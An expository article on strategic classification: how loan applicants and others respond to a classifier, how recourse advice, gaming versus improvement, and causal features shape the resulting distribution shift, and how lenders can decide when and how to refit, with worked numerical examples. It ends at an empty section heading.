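# When to retrain a classifier that people respond to: strategic classification, recourse and distribution shift

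## How people respond to a classifier, and why retraining becomes a choice

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into classes. Lenders use classifiers to decide who gets a loan, and employers use them to decide who gets an interview. People who know or guess how such a rule works can change the facts it uses about them, with some effort or expense, to get a favourable decision. Strategic classification is the branch of machine learning that studies how to learn a classifier when people can do this. Their changes also alter the data the operator would use to train the next version, so retraining, which is ordinarily maintenance, becomes a decision with its own consequences.

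The running example is a lender. The lender knows some *features* of each applicant, such as income, debts, number of credit cards and years of education. The *outcome* is whether the applicant repays, and an applicant who would repay is *qualified*. The lender trains a model on records of past loans to turn features into a score, and accepts everyone whose score reaches a *threshold*. To *refit* the model is to train it again on newer records, which include people who changed something because of the old model.

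### The response as a game

Senders of spam rewrite their templates until the current filters give them a low spam score, so tomorrow's messages depend on today's filter. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) models this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower sees it before responding. The email provider leads by fixing a filter, and the senders follow by altering their messages, at a cost that grows with the size of the alteration. A fraudster's profit is not the exact inverse of the provider's loss, so the model does not make the worst-case assumption, found in much earlier work, that the adversary wants only to hurt the filter. A game of simultaneous moves would also fit poorly, since a sender can probe the filter before writing.

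Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, carried the same order of play over to people facing decisions about school, work or credit. The lender publishes a rule f, which gives +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. A person with features x can move to other features x′ at a cost c(x, x′), and picks the move that pays best:

Δ(x) = the x′ that maximises f(x′) − c(x, x′)

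A rejected person gains 2 by going from −1 to +1, so they move only if they can reach an accepted position at a cost of less than 2. (Where a paper writes acceptance as 1 and rejection as 0, the gain is 1 and the reasoning is the same.) People whom the lender already accepts stay where they are, and so do people too far from the line to reach it for less than 2. If longer moves cost more, the people who move all start in a band just below the line and stop at the line, because moving further would add to their cost without adding to their gain.

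In this original version, a person's true outcome depends on the features they started with, so altering those features doesn't change it. Hardt and colleagues gave the example of the number of books in the parents' home, which correlates strongly with a child's success at school. If an admissions office used that number, parents could fill an attic with unread books without making the child a better student. The lender therefore aims to choose f so that its decision on the altered features matches the true outcome for the original ones.

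The formula describes people who know the rule and calculate perfectly, which no loan applicant does. Hardt and colleagues pointed out that keeping the rule secret is still a weak defence, because information leaks and outsiders can learn a good deal from the decisions. Sometimes the operator also tells people about the rule.

### Recourse: when the operator names the change

*Recourse* is advice to a rejected person on what to change in order to be accepted later. Its commonest form is the *counterfactual explanation*, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. Their example is a loan applicant who learns that an income of £45,000, instead of the actual £30,000, would have secured the loan. To find such a statement, one holds the model fixed and searches for the nearest x′ that gets the wanted score y′:

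minimise λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model's numerical score, and d is the sum of the changes in all the features, each divided by how much that feature typically varies. We increase the weight λ until the score at x′ is close enough to y′. Measuring distance this way tends to leave most features unchanged, so the resulting advice is short.

The nearest change is not always one that a person can make. When Wachter and colleagues ran the method on a model that predicted law students' grades, the counterfactuals for Black students included a change of race. This is useful evidence about the model, but a student cannot act on it. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) therefore limits the search to actions that a person could take, and looks for the easiest one that would change the decision. Its hypothetical applicant could change the decision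 by going from five credit cards to three, cutting debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or opening both a savings account and a retirement account. The search can also prove that no feasible action would change the decision, in which case the applicant has no recourse under that model.

Recourse and strategic classification are nearly identical mathematically. For anyone who moves at all, the best response Δ(x) is the accepted position with the lowest cost, and a counterfactual explanation that uses the same cost function gives the same position. The literature on strategic classification mostly treats the move as a threat to accuracy, while the literature on recourse treats it as a service to the applicant. With recourse, people no longer have to work out the best response themselves.

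Recourse also involves something like a promise that a person who makes the recommended changes will get the outcome they want. Ustun and colleagues defined recourse as the ability to obtain a desired outcome from a *fixed* model. But saving money or paying down debt takes months, and *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) points out that the operator may have updated the model by the time the person reapplies.

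### Gaming, improvement and three kinds of feature

Whether this is a problem for the lender depends on what happens to repayment. *Gaming* means changing features in a way that alters the prediction but not the true outcome, while *improvement* means changing them in a way that makes the true outcome better. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) formalised the distinction and illustrated it with a software company that screens job applicants partly on their contributions to open-source projects. Suppose applicants respond by contributing more. If contributing makes people more skilled, they have improved; if skilled people merely tend to contribute, they have gamed the screen. The two cases differ in the direction of cause and effect, but the company sees the same behaviour in both, and the past data may look alike too.

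A small causal diagram for the lender, with arrows running from cause to effect, holds the three kinds of feature that matter here:

- income → qualification → bills paid on time
- qualification ← socioeconomic status (unobserved) → education

Income is a *cause feature*, one that influences the outcome, so changing it can change the outcome. The record of bills paid on time is an *effect feature*, one that the outcome influences. If a relative pays the bills for a year, the record improves, but the applicant is as likely to default as before. Education is a *correlated feature* in this diagram. It predicts repayment only because both share an unobserved cause. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* that income and education might have these roles. Education arguably raises income, which would make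 it a cause too.

Recourse can steer people to any of the three. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, imagine a company that tells rejected software engineers either to earn a master's degree or to be more active on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The degree teaches engineering, whereas GitHub activity only reflects skill, and tools exist that generate daily entries automatically. A plain counterfactual explanation does not distinguish between the two pieces of advice, because it uses no causal model. Wachter and colleagues deliberately left one out, arguing that accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to a lay audience. That is a fair defence of an explanation meant to help someone understand or contest a decision, but it is weaker when thousands of people act on the explanation. Avasarala, Gupta and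 colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, describe loan applicants who open dummy credit card accounts to raise their scores, which has no effect on their ability to repay.

Miller and colleagues show that whether people game a classifier or improve depends on how hard each change is to make, as well as on whether the classifier uses causes or effects of the outcome. In their example, a cause X raises the outcome Y, which in turn raises an effect Z, and the classifier uses only Z. If raising X and Z together is easier than raising Z alone, people raise both, and the outcome improves even though the classifier never used the cause. Predicting the response therefore requires the causal diagram and an idea of how hard each change is.

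### What the response does to the data

After people respond to the deployed model, the lender faces the *induced distribution*, which is the distribution of features and outcomes that the model has caused. It can differ from the old distribution in two ways: *covariate shift*, where the mix of features changes but the chance of a good outcome at given features stays the same, and *conditional shift*, where that chance changes.

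*Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) works out which kind of response produces which shift. If a rule uses only features that correlate with repayment but don't cause it, people can move to x′ without changing how likely they are to repay. The chance of repayment at x′ then becomes a weighted average over everyone who ends up there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 of 100 applicants with three credit cards used to repay. Another 100 now close two cards to get down to three, and 60 of them repay, as they would have done anyway. Repayment among people with three cards falls from 90% to 75%. This conditional shift occurs in addition to the change in how many applicants have each number of cards.

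With a rule that uses only cause features, the outcome moves along with the person. Someone who arrives at a higher income then repays at the rate that has always held for that income, so only the mix changes and the response amounts to covariate shift. The result needs a condition: the cause features must be independent of the unobserved causes. If people with high incomes also tend to have wealthy families, and family wealth helps with repayment, then a newcomer to a high income lacks part of what made the old rate so good, and the chance at given features moves after all. (König and colleagues, summarising this paper in passing, have it the other way round, with gaming changing only the mix. The proofs support the version given here.)

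### From the drift alarm to the refit

Operators rarely begin from any of this. They begin from a monitor. A drift detector compares incoming data with a reference sample, usually the training data, and raises an alarm when the two differ by more than a set amount. Credit scoring relies widely on the population stability index, or PSI. One divides a feature into bins and takes the share of people in each bin in the reference data, pᵢ, and in the current data, qᵢ:

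PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The index is zero when the shares are equal. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, gives 0.2 as the standard industry threshold for an alarm. *SmartMLOps Studio* (2025), a design for a machine-learning workbench, flags a model for retraining when the index passes a threshold, typically 0.25. When observed performance drops, another rule starts a pipeline that automatically retrains and deploys the model.

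A PSI alarm alone is weak evidence that a classifier needs retraining. When Singh drew daily batches from unchanged data for 30 days, the alarm went off on all 30 days with 50 people in a batch, and on 1.6 days on average with 200. Even when the data has changed, the alarm doesn't show whether the model has got worse. *CredWise* (2026), a study of a credit-risk system, compared loan data from 2007–2016 with later years. The PSI for the share of available revolving credit that borrowers were using rose from 0.10 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2018, above both alarm thresholds, but *CredWise* cautions that drift alone does not show that the model has got worse, or why the data moved. PSI on features also has a more basic limit here, because it doesn't use outcomes and so gives the same reading for gaming and improvement that move the same features equally far.

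Refitting makes sense when the drift has a cause outside the lender, such as a recession, because recent records then predict next year better than older ones do. When people are responding to the model, recent records describe behaviour under a rule the lender is about to replace, and people will respond to the new rule in turn. Repeated refits may settle on a *performatively stable* model, which refitting on the data it induces would leave unchanged. That model need not be *performatively optimal*, which means having the lowest error when each model is measured on the data it induces. A refit can also break *performative validity*, the property that people who followed advice on how to be accepted are still accepted after the refit.

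The alternatives are ordinary. For models of borrower risk, *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) compares retraining every year on a three-year window with policies that recalibrate, retrain or do both only when drift passes a threshold. American bank regulators leave the choice open. Under the Federal Reserve's non-binding *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a model that no longer performs as expected "may warrant overlays, adjustment, or redevelopment".

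For a lender whose applicants respond, there are five options, and they can be combined:

- Leave the model as it is and live with the errors that the response has brought.
- Refit it on data that include the response.
- Keep the scores and move the threshold, for instance upwards, so that a small cheap change no longer suffices.
- Change the features, dropping those that people can alter without altering the outcome and giving up whatever those features predicted.
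- Keep the classifier and change the advice, so that rejected applicants hear only of changes that make them likelier to repay.

Leaving a classifier unchanged doesn't guarantee that the score needed for approval will stay the same. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) considers applicants who compete for limited resources. If a lender can fund only so many loans and many applicants raise their scores at once, the score needed for a loan rises.

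### The score example

The following sections use one numerical example. Each applicant has a single score, and scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Only applicants at 0.5 or above are qualified. Applicants can raise their scores by up to 0.2, but they do so only if it gets them accepted, and they stop at the acceptance threshold. In the terms of the game, acceptance is worth 0.2, and the distance moved is subtracted from the applicant's payoff.

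The example comes in two versions. In the gaming version, raising the score does not change whether an applicant is qualified, so someone who goes from 0.4 to 0.5 would still default. The score behaves like an effect feature or a correlated one. In the improvement version, the score is a cause feature: qualification follows the new score, and the same applicant would repay. To let a reader count every error by hand, the example leaves out the dozens of features real lenders use, applicants' unequal means, and outcomes that no score fully determines.

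## Finding out which features cause the outcome

The lender's old records fit both versions of the score example equally well, because the outcomes differ only once people respond. With the threshold at 0.5, the fifth of applicants who score between 0.3 and 0.5 raise their scores to 0.5. A refit then raises the threshold in the gaming version, which excludes these applicants, but leaves it unchanged in the improvement version. To predict what a refit will do, the lender has to find out whether the score causes repayment.

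### Gaming and improvement as counterfactuals

Miller and colleagues define the two kinds of response by asking what an applicant's outcome would have been with the new features, given that they started with the old ones. Answering this counterfactual question requires a *structural causal model*, in which each variable has an equation that computes it from its direct causes and a noise term. The noise term stands for everything the model leaves out.

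Let X be an applicant's income, Y their ability to repay and Z their record of paying bills, on arbitrary scales, with Y = X + U and Z = Y + V. An applicant with X = 2, Y = 3 and Z = 3.5 has noise terms U = 1 and V = 0.5, which stay fixed because they describe the person. If the applicant raises their income to 4, the equations give Y = 5 and Z = 5.5. If instead a relative pays the bills until Z reaches 5.5, the payments override the equation for Z and leave Y at 3. A classifier that uses only Z gives the applicant the same score in both cases.

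A lender sees the features before the outcome, so the definition averages over all the noise values that fit the applicant's original features. The improvement that a classifier f brings about is then

I(f) = average outcome after people respond to f − average outcome before

Miller and colleagues say that f encourages improvement if I(f) is above zero, and gaming otherwise. Since I(f) is an average, it can be positive even when many individuals game. They also define the same difference separately for applicants with given features. I(f) has the form of a treatment effect in medicine, with exposure to the classifier as the treatment.

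### Why rewarding improvement takes causal knowledge

Suppose a lender had a procedure that takes past data and the cost of each possible change, and returns a classifier with I(f) above zero, or reports that none exists. Miller and colleagues prove that anyone with such a procedure could also use it to work out causal diagrams. The proof starts from a diagram whose links are known but whose arrowheads are missing, and goes as follows:

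1. Pick two linked variables, A and B, and treat B as the outcome.
2. Set the costs so that changing A is free and changing anything else costs more than any decision is worth.
3. Ask the procedure for a classifier that improves B.
4. If the arrow runs from A to B, some change to A raises B on average, and a classifier can reward exactly that change. The procedure must therefore return a classifier.
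5. If the arrow runs from B to A, nothing people do to A can move B, so the procedure must report failure.
6. Repeat for every link. One call per link fills in all the arrowheads.

Step 4 assumes that changing a cause can always raise the average value of its effect. Miller and colleagues prove this for a large class of models in which the noise is added, as in the income example. The assumption fails if Y equals X times a random factor that averages zero, because changing X then affects how widely Y varies but cannot raise Y's average.

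Past data alone generally can't establish the direction of causation, so no procedure that uses only such data can reliably produce classifiers that reward improvement. Miller and colleagues write that their results "are not hardness results per se", because the difficulty is the ordinary one of inferring causes from observation, and experiments can overcome it. The theorem also concerns a procedure that works for any outcome and any costs, whereas a lender needs to know only the causal relationships that bear on repayment. But the proof assumes that there are no hidden common causes, which lenders can't count on.

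### Asking an expert, or running an experiment

The easiest way to get causal knowledge is to have someone who knows the business draw the diagram. Avasarala and colleagues take such a diagram from a loan model in earlier research, with seven features (gender, age, education, loan amount, loan duration, income and savings), and use regression only to estimate the strength of each arrow. They can then calculate how a change in one feature affects the others. If a unit of education adds 0.4 to income, and a unit of income adds 0.5 to savings, then a unit of education adds 0.2 to savings along that path, and the total effect is the sum over all paths. In one of their simulations, nobody could change savings directly, but savings still shifted substantially because applicants changed features that affect savings.

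The regression still returns a plausible number if the expert has drawn an arrow backwards. Algorithms for *causal discovery* try to infer the arrows from data, and expert knowledge can narrow their search. *Operationalizing Longitudinal Causal Discovery Under Real-World Workflow Constraints* (2026) allows only arrows that are possible given the workflow that produced the data. It reports a small set of recurring arrows, with uncertainty intervals from repeated resampling, rather than one dense diagram. A lender can use the intervals to see which arrows are too uncertain to base a refit on.

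An experiment gives firmer knowledge. The lender could help a randomly chosen half of a group of applicants to raise one feature, lend to the whole group and compare repayment between the halves. Because chance decides who gets the help, hidden causes are on average the same in both halves. The lender can also base its decisions on a single feature for a while, observe what happens to outcomes as people change it, and then move on to the next. Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2021), in *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics*, point out that a bank may not want to lend "blindly", ignoring most of what it knows about a customer, just to learn which features matter. They suggest learning from the model updates that banks make anyway.

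### Past models as experiments

Each time the lender changes its model, it changes applicants' incentives. Three papers from 2020 and 2021 use this to find out which features cause the outcome. All three assume that the outcome is a number, such as the amount repaid, and that it is a linear function of the features, so each unit of a feature adds a fixed amount. They also assume that people know the current rule and respond to it, and that the operator later sees everyone's true outcome.

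**Testing one reward at a time.** In *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020) look for the rule that produces the best outcomes. The operator first publishes a rule with no rewards and records the average outcome. Then, for each visible feature, it publishes a rule that rewards only that feature and records how much the average changes. Because everything is linear, the operator can work out from these changes how much weight to give each feature. With d features this takes d + 1 rounds, which the operator can run at the same time on separate groups.

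Their example is a car insurer who sees whether customers own a car, drive a minivan and have a motorcycle licence, but not how defensively they drive. Only the licence and defensive driving reduce accident costs, by 1 per unit each. Customers can buy a new car, which makes them drive more defensively by 2 units to protect it. Or they can learn to ride a motorcycle, which earns them the licence but makes them more reckless, by 2 units. The test gives these results:

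- Rewarding car ownership reduces accident costs by 2.
- Rewarding minivans changes nothing, because neither action involves one.
- Rewarding licences raises costs by 1, since the licence saves 1 and the recklessness costs 2.

The insurer should therefore reward car ownership and penalise the licence, even though, of the two, only the licence is a cause of safety. The method finds this without knowledge of the hidden feature or the actions open to customers. It shows the effect of each reward, which is more useful to many operators than the causal weights. Shavit and colleagues have another method for finding those weights, but it works only if every feature that affects the outcome is visible.

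Accuracy drops substantially while the operator tries out the rules. Shavit and colleagues recommend the approach for settings where outcomes arrive soon after decisions, which excludes many long-term loans.

Bechavod and colleagues show that ordinary retraining on people's responses can be enough to recover the causal weights. They imagine a university where applicants' school grades and the make of car their parents arrive in on visit day both predict success. If the university rewards expensive cars, families rent them, the correlation between cars and success weakens, and cars get less weight in the next refit. If it rewards grades, students study and do better at university, so grades keep their weight.

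Suppose two features were always equal in the old data, and only the first affects the outcome, with a true weight of 1. A model with weights (0.5, 0.5) fits these data as well as the true weights (1, 0). If someone with 0.4 on both features then raises the second to 0.6, the model predicts 0.5, but the outcome is still 0.4. Once enough people do this, only the weights (1, 0) fit the data.

The operator in this model refits at intervals, by least squares on all the data so far. Each applicant has a limited amount of effort and puts it all into the feature that raises the score most per unit of effort. Bechavod and colleagues prove that the refitted weights approach the true ones for every feature that enough people have changed. The guarantee doesn't cover features that nobody changes, and retraining can keep the wrong weights for those. In their example, everyone starts at zero on two features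 with true weights 1 and 2, and the first model happens to favour feature 1. Everyone changes feature 1, so the data contain no information about the effect of feature 2. If the operator chooses the smallest weights that fit, a common convention, the refit gives (1, 0). People then keep changing feature 1, and feature 2 stays at zero permanently even though its true weight is larger.

Their remedy is to put a large weight on directions the data have not yet covered, so that people move in those directions. This works mathematically, but a lender would be deliberately rewarding features it knows nothing about.

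**Using the rules as instruments.** Bechavod and colleagues assume that no hidden cause affects both the features and the outcome. Harris, Ngo and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression*, drop that assumption. They borrow a tool from economics, the *instrumental variable*, which is something that shifts a feature without being connected to the outcome in any other way. The deployed rule can serve as one if it meets three conditions:

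- It influences the features.
- It influences the outcome only through those features.
- It is independent of applicants' hidden characteristics.

Write w for the weights of the deployed rule and β for the true effects. An applicant starts with features b and changes them in proportion to the rewards, so that x = b + Rw, where R describes how strongly people respond. The outcome is y = β·x + o, where o holds all the unobserved influences. Ordinary regression of y on x goes wrong when b and o are related, for instance because a wealthy family raises both. The two-stage method avoids comparing applicants with different starting points, and compares periods with different rules:

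1. Regress x on w. The slope, Ω, estimates the average of R.
2. Regress y on w. The slope, λ, estimates the average of R times β.
3. Compute β = Ω⁻¹λ, which with a single feature is just λ divided by Ω.

Suppose a lender gives savings a weight of 1 in the first year and 2 in the second. Each unit of weight leads applicants to save 2 more (in thousands of dollars). Every extra thousand saved raises the amount repaid by 0.5, and coming from a wealthy family adds 4. Half of the applicants come from wealthy families, but the lender doesn't know which ones.

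| Year | Weight on savings | Family | Savings | Amount repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | wealthy | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 1 | other | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | wealthy | 10 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | other | 6 | 3 |

Average savings rise from 6 to 8, so Ω = 2. Average repayment rises from 5 to 6, so λ = 1. The estimated effect is 1/2 = 0.5, which is correct. Ordinary regression on the same four rows gives 1.3, because applicants with high savings also tend to have wealthy families. If savings had no effect, ordinary regression would still give 0.8, and the two-stage method would give 0.

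Harris and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation based on the records of 1,000 students. They set the true effect of SAT scores (a US admissions test) on college grades to zero and let simulated applicants respond to changing rules. With ordinary regression, the estimated effect of every 100 SAT points was about 0.05 grade points, while the two-stage estimate approached zero. The simulated applicants followed the model's assumptions, so this confirms the arithmetic but can't show that real applicants behave this way.

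The independence condition is the easiest to break. Suppose a recession in the second year cuts every repayment by 1. Average repayment then stays at 5, so λ is 0 and the lender concludes that saving has no effect on repayment. A lender who refits *because* its applicants have changed has the same problem, since the rule and the applicants change together. Harris and colleagues recommend choosing rules independently of the applicants, for example by adding small random changes to a reasonable rule, though they acknowledge that some will find random rules unfair.

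The condition that the rule must act only through the visible features fails in the car insurer example, because rewarding car ownership also changes how people drive, which the insurer can't see. An insurer who varied only that reward would find that ownership rises by 1 and the outcome by 2, and would conclude that ownership has an effect of 2 when the true effect is 0. Harris and colleagues say that their method does not work in the model of Shavit and colleagues. Their method suits hidden characteristics that applicants can't easily change, such as family background. The approach of Shavit and colleagues is safer when the hidden characteristic is something people may acquire while trying to improve their score, such as financial discipline.

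### When a refit teaches the operator something

Few lenders vary their rules on purpose, but most have a series of past models. Those models and the data that followed them reveal the effect of a feature under these conditions:

- *The outcome is linear in the features.* A yes-or-no outcome fits only if the chance of repayment rises by the same amount with every unit. In the score example it jumps from 0 to 1 at 0.5, so these proofs do not cover it.
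- *The rules varied enough.* Many people must have changed the feature, and not always in step with another one. The error bound of Harris and colleagues depends on the variance of the weights: if the spread of the weights is half as wide, the lender needs sixteen times as many applicants for the same guarantee.
- *The changes were real.* Bechavod and colleagues point out that faked changes never affect the outcome, whichever feature people fake. A lender whose applicants overstate their income would learn that income does not matter.
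- *The operator sees the true outcomes of everyone who responded.* Lenders see repayment only from people who got a loan.
- *Hidden causes do not interfere.* Plain refitting needs hidden influences on the outcome to be unrelated to the features. The two-stage method tolerates them if they are fixed and unrelated to the choice of rule.

Missing outcomes can make the estimate less precise and can even give it the wrong sign. Suppose the lender in the table approves only applicants with savings of at least 6. In the first year, it observes repayments only from wealthy families, and these average 8. In the second year, the other applicants also qualify, and the average falls to 6. Applicants' savings have risen by 2, so the two-stage method estimates an effect of −1, which would mean that saving makes people repay less.

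A lender therefore learns little about causes, even from many years of data, if it refits to nearly the same weights every year and learns only from approved loans. The evidence for the three methods consists of proofs and, for one of them, the student simulation. Harris and colleagues caution that operators must check how people respond in their own setting before relying on the estimates.

### When the diagram is incomplete

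Even a careful diagram leaves things out, most often a hidden common cause. Such a cause is best known for affecting correlated features, such as education in the lender's diagram. Góis and colleagues prove that once people respond, a classifier that uses such features can have an unlimited expected loss, while one restricted to cause features cannot. In their diagram, the hidden cause does not affect the cause features, but the lender's hidden cause, family wealth, plausibly affects income and savings as well as education.

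In the table, savings both increase repayment and indicate family wealth. The ordinary regression weight of 1.3 is the sum of the true effect of savings, 0.5, and another 0.8 that comes from their link with family wealth. Much of the literature doesn't allow for a feature that is both a cause and a proxy. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey, describes some models that divide features into causal ones and proxies. A lender who followed that scheme would treat savings as causal, keep the weight of 1.3, and expect an applicant who saves an extra $1,000 to repay $1,300 more, when the actual increase would be $500.

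But a weight of 0.5 discards information that existing savings provide about people who have not responded. Shavit and colleagues prove that, if people's changes are unrelated to their starting features, the prediction error splits into the error on people's original features and the error in predicting how their changes affect the outcome. A high weight on savings reduces the first error and increases the second. The best weight moves towards the true effect as more applicants respond.

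Features that only measure a cause raise a different problem. An exam score measures mastery of a subject, and a student can raise it by studying or by cheating. The score itself causes nothing, but it behaves like a cause as long as people raise it by studying. An estimate from past rules therefore depends on the methods people used at the time. When an easier method appears, such as the tools that generate GitHub activity, the old estimate no longer holds, even though neither the feature nor the classifier has changed.

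How people improve can matter even when every available method leads to real improvement. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of cholesterol, which contributes to heart disease. Patients can lower it through diet or medication, and a doctor may prefer diet because the drugs can have significant side effects. The causal diagram shows that both work, but the operator still has to decide which to encourage.

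Efthymiou and colleagues also study applicants who know which features in the diagram affect which others, but have only a rough idea how strongly. These applicants put more effort into features they expect to matter more, and less into those whose effect they are unsure of. This can steer them away from the changes the lender wants. It also limits what the lender can learn by retraining, because it will have little data on features that applicants avoid out of uncertainty. Clear advice about those features could help both applicants and the lender.

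The operator's own uncertainty about the causal diagram has received less attention. Avasarala and colleagues, who analyse recourse and retraining together, assume that the operator knows the diagram. They leave to future work how to learn it or allow for errors in it. For now, a lender with two plausible diagrams can work out what refitting the classifier would do under each. If the results differ, the arrow responsible for the difference is worth testing with an experiment.

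## Reading the shift before reacting to it

A change in the features alone cannot tell the lender whether to refit. The table shows the score example with the threshold at 0.5, before and after applicants respond:

| Score | Share before | Share after | Qualified after gaming | Qualified after improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.3 | 30% | 30% | none | none |
| 0.3 to just below 0.5 | 20% | 0% | – | – |
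| exactly 0.5 | about 0% | 20% | none | all |
| above 0.5 | 50% | 50% | all | all |

The histograms are identical in the two versions. With two bins, one on each side of the threshold, the PSI is 0.17 in both cases, below the usual alarm level of 0.2. But the lender wrongly accepts 20% of all applicants in the gaming version and makes no errors in the improvement version.

The lender can use true outcomes to tell the two apart, but the average outcome is not enough. In the gaming version, 50 of every 70 borrowers repay, or 71%. A recession that made 29% of borrowers default at every score would produce the same average. After gaming, however, all the defaults occur at 0.5 and every borrower at 0.8 still repays, while in the recession only 71% of borrowers at 0.8 repay. The lender therefore has to compare outcomes close to the threshold with outcomes well above it.

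### Where the two shifts come from

If a rule uses only features that do not cause the outcome, the repayment rate at any position becomes an average over everyone who ends up there, as with the applicants who closed credit cards. Horowitz and Rosenfeld derive this average in their first lemma. At a score of 0.5 in the gaming version, the movers come from scores between 0.3 and 0.5, where nobody was qualified, so the new rate is zero. The average depends only on the old data and how people respond, so a lender that knew the response exactly could calculate the new rates without waiting for defaults. But more data on the same features would not help it tell the movers from the people who were already there, because their features are now the same.

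The second lemma explains why a rule that uses only cause features shifts only the mix, if those features are independent of the unobserved causes. A person whose income rises keeps their unobserved characteristics, such as job security, and these and the new income together determine whether they repay. Under independence, these characteristics are distributed the same way among the newcomers as among the people who already had that income, so the same share of them repays.

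Suppose that at some high income, people with secure jobs repay and the rest default, and that 70% of people at every income have secure jobs. People who newly reach that income then also repay at a rate of 70%. If only 40% of these newcomers have secure jobs, and as many people arrive as were there before, the overall repayment rate there falls to 55%, even though nobody has gamed anything. A third lemma covers the general case by comparing how common each hidden characteristic is at a given position after the response with how common it is in the whole population. If the two are nearly equal for every hidden characteristic, the response is close to pure covariate shift.

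*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) assumes that people who change their features then have the same chance of a good outcome as people who already had those features. This removes the need to sort features into causes and non-causes. For a single score, the paper proves that the best threshold under this assumption is at least as high as the best threshold when people do not respond, and no higher than the best threshold when people only game the score. A lender that misreads the shift can therefore set its threshold too high or too low. A lender that is unsure how to read the shift has to test the assumption.

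### Learning under both shifts

Real models usually mix cause features with correlated ones, so both shifts happen at once. Horowitz and Rosenfeld's algorithm, CSERM, deals with them separately. It works as follows:

1. On data from before the response, train a model h that predicts the outcome from the cause features and the correlated features. The correlated features stand in for the unobserved causes.
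2. For any candidate classifier, calculate where each person would move. For those who move, use h to predict the new outcome from their *new* cause features and their *old* correlated features. For the rest, keep the recorded outcome.
3. Deploy the classifier with the fewest errors on these predicted outcomes, and collect data on the people who respond to it.
4. These people have altered their correlated features, so estimate the original values by averaging over the places from which they could have come.
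5. Add the repaired records to the training data for h, and repeat.

An optional term favours classifiers that send people to regions of the feature space with little data, so that h learns about those regions. The term shrinks each round.

Horowitz and Rosenfeld tested this over ten rounds on two public datasets, one of credit card transactions and one of social network users, some of them spammers. The features were real, but the researchers simulated the responses and used a fitted function to decide how outcomes changed. They set the cost of moving so that about half the people moved in the first round. The table gives the average accuracy over 15 random splits of the data:

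| Method | Card fraud | Spam |
|---|---|---|
| Train once and ignore the response | 66.7% | 75.4% |
| Refit each round on the latest data | 75.8% | 77.2% |
| Refit each round on all data so far | 71.6% | 78.7% |
| Refit on all data, cause features only | 63.6% | 79.1% |
| Anticipate moves, treat outcomes as fixed | 78.4% | 84.0% |
| CSERM | 86.6% | 92.4% |
| CSERM with the extra term | 87.8% | 92.7% |

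Plain refitting on the latest records helped on the fraud data, but on the spam data the gain was within the margin of error. Keeping only the features that cause the outcome avoids gaming, but it was the worst option on the fraud data because it discarded too much information.

On the fraud data, CSERM was more accurate than an ordinary classifier is on people who never respond (77.5%). It did this by encouraging moves that turned bad outcomes into good ones, which happened to 13.8% of people in the version with the extra term. But it left people worse off on average. Their benefit from the decisions, minus the cost of moving, was −0.65, compared with 0.25 under the classifier that ignored their responses.

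For the spam data, the researchers built in a causal feature that improves the outcome up to a point and worsens it beyond that. The method that treats outcomes as fixed pushed 7.2% of people past that point, from a good outcome to a bad one. Its accuracy was 84.0%, but it appeared to be 91.2% when measured against the old outcomes. An operator who checks a new model only against records from before people responded to it could overestimate its accuracy in the same way.

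The advantage shrinks when few people move. When moving took four times as much effort, refitting on the latest fraud data reached 77.8%, and CSERM with the extra term reached 79.1%. On the spam data, refitting on the latest data did slightly worse than never refitting (83.3% against 85.4%), though that gap is barely larger than one standard error, and each refit used only 200 records.

CSERM relies on knowing how hard it is for people to change their features and which features are causes. When the researchers deliberately gave it wrong feature types, accuracy fell slowly. Even with every type wrong, it did no worse than the method that treats outcomes as fixed. Dropping the mislabelled features reduced accuracy far more. This is some evidence for keeping a feature and guessing its type when a lender is unsure which type it is, although it comes from simulated responses on two datasets.

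### A pile-up at the threshold

A lender that only wants to know what kind of shift it faces can start by checking the distribution of scores near the threshold, which is simpler and requires no outcome data. If people respond to a known threshold and stop once they reach it, the distribution has a spike on the accepted side and a dip on the other.

A large real example comes from Colombia, where municipalities interviewed poor households from 1994 to 2003 and gave each family a poverty score from 0 (poorest) to 100. In towns, families with a score of 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the records of about 18 million people. The government gave local officials the scoring formula some time after July 1997. In 1998 a sharp jump in the number of scores appeared exactly at 47, and it grew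 in the following years.

The spike shows that somebody responded, but not that they gamed the score, since the improvement version of the score example has the same spike. In Colombia, other evidence showed gaming. Camacho and Conover looked for families whose answers were almost identical to those of others in the same municipality and month, and flagged about 415,000 people in places where such matches were unusually common. Of these, 97% had scores below the cutoff. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day, all with a score of 31. Most recorded scores matched those the researchers recalculated from the answers, so whoever cheated had mainly changed the answers rather than the scores. The evidence points to local officials more than to the families. If a lender's brokers or branch staff enter the data, they may be the ones changing it, rather than the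 applicants.

The absence of a spike is weaker evidence than its presence, because people who don't know the threshold may overshoot it, and some changes, such as finishing a degree, raise a score by a large amount at once.

### Movers, non-movers and reapplicants

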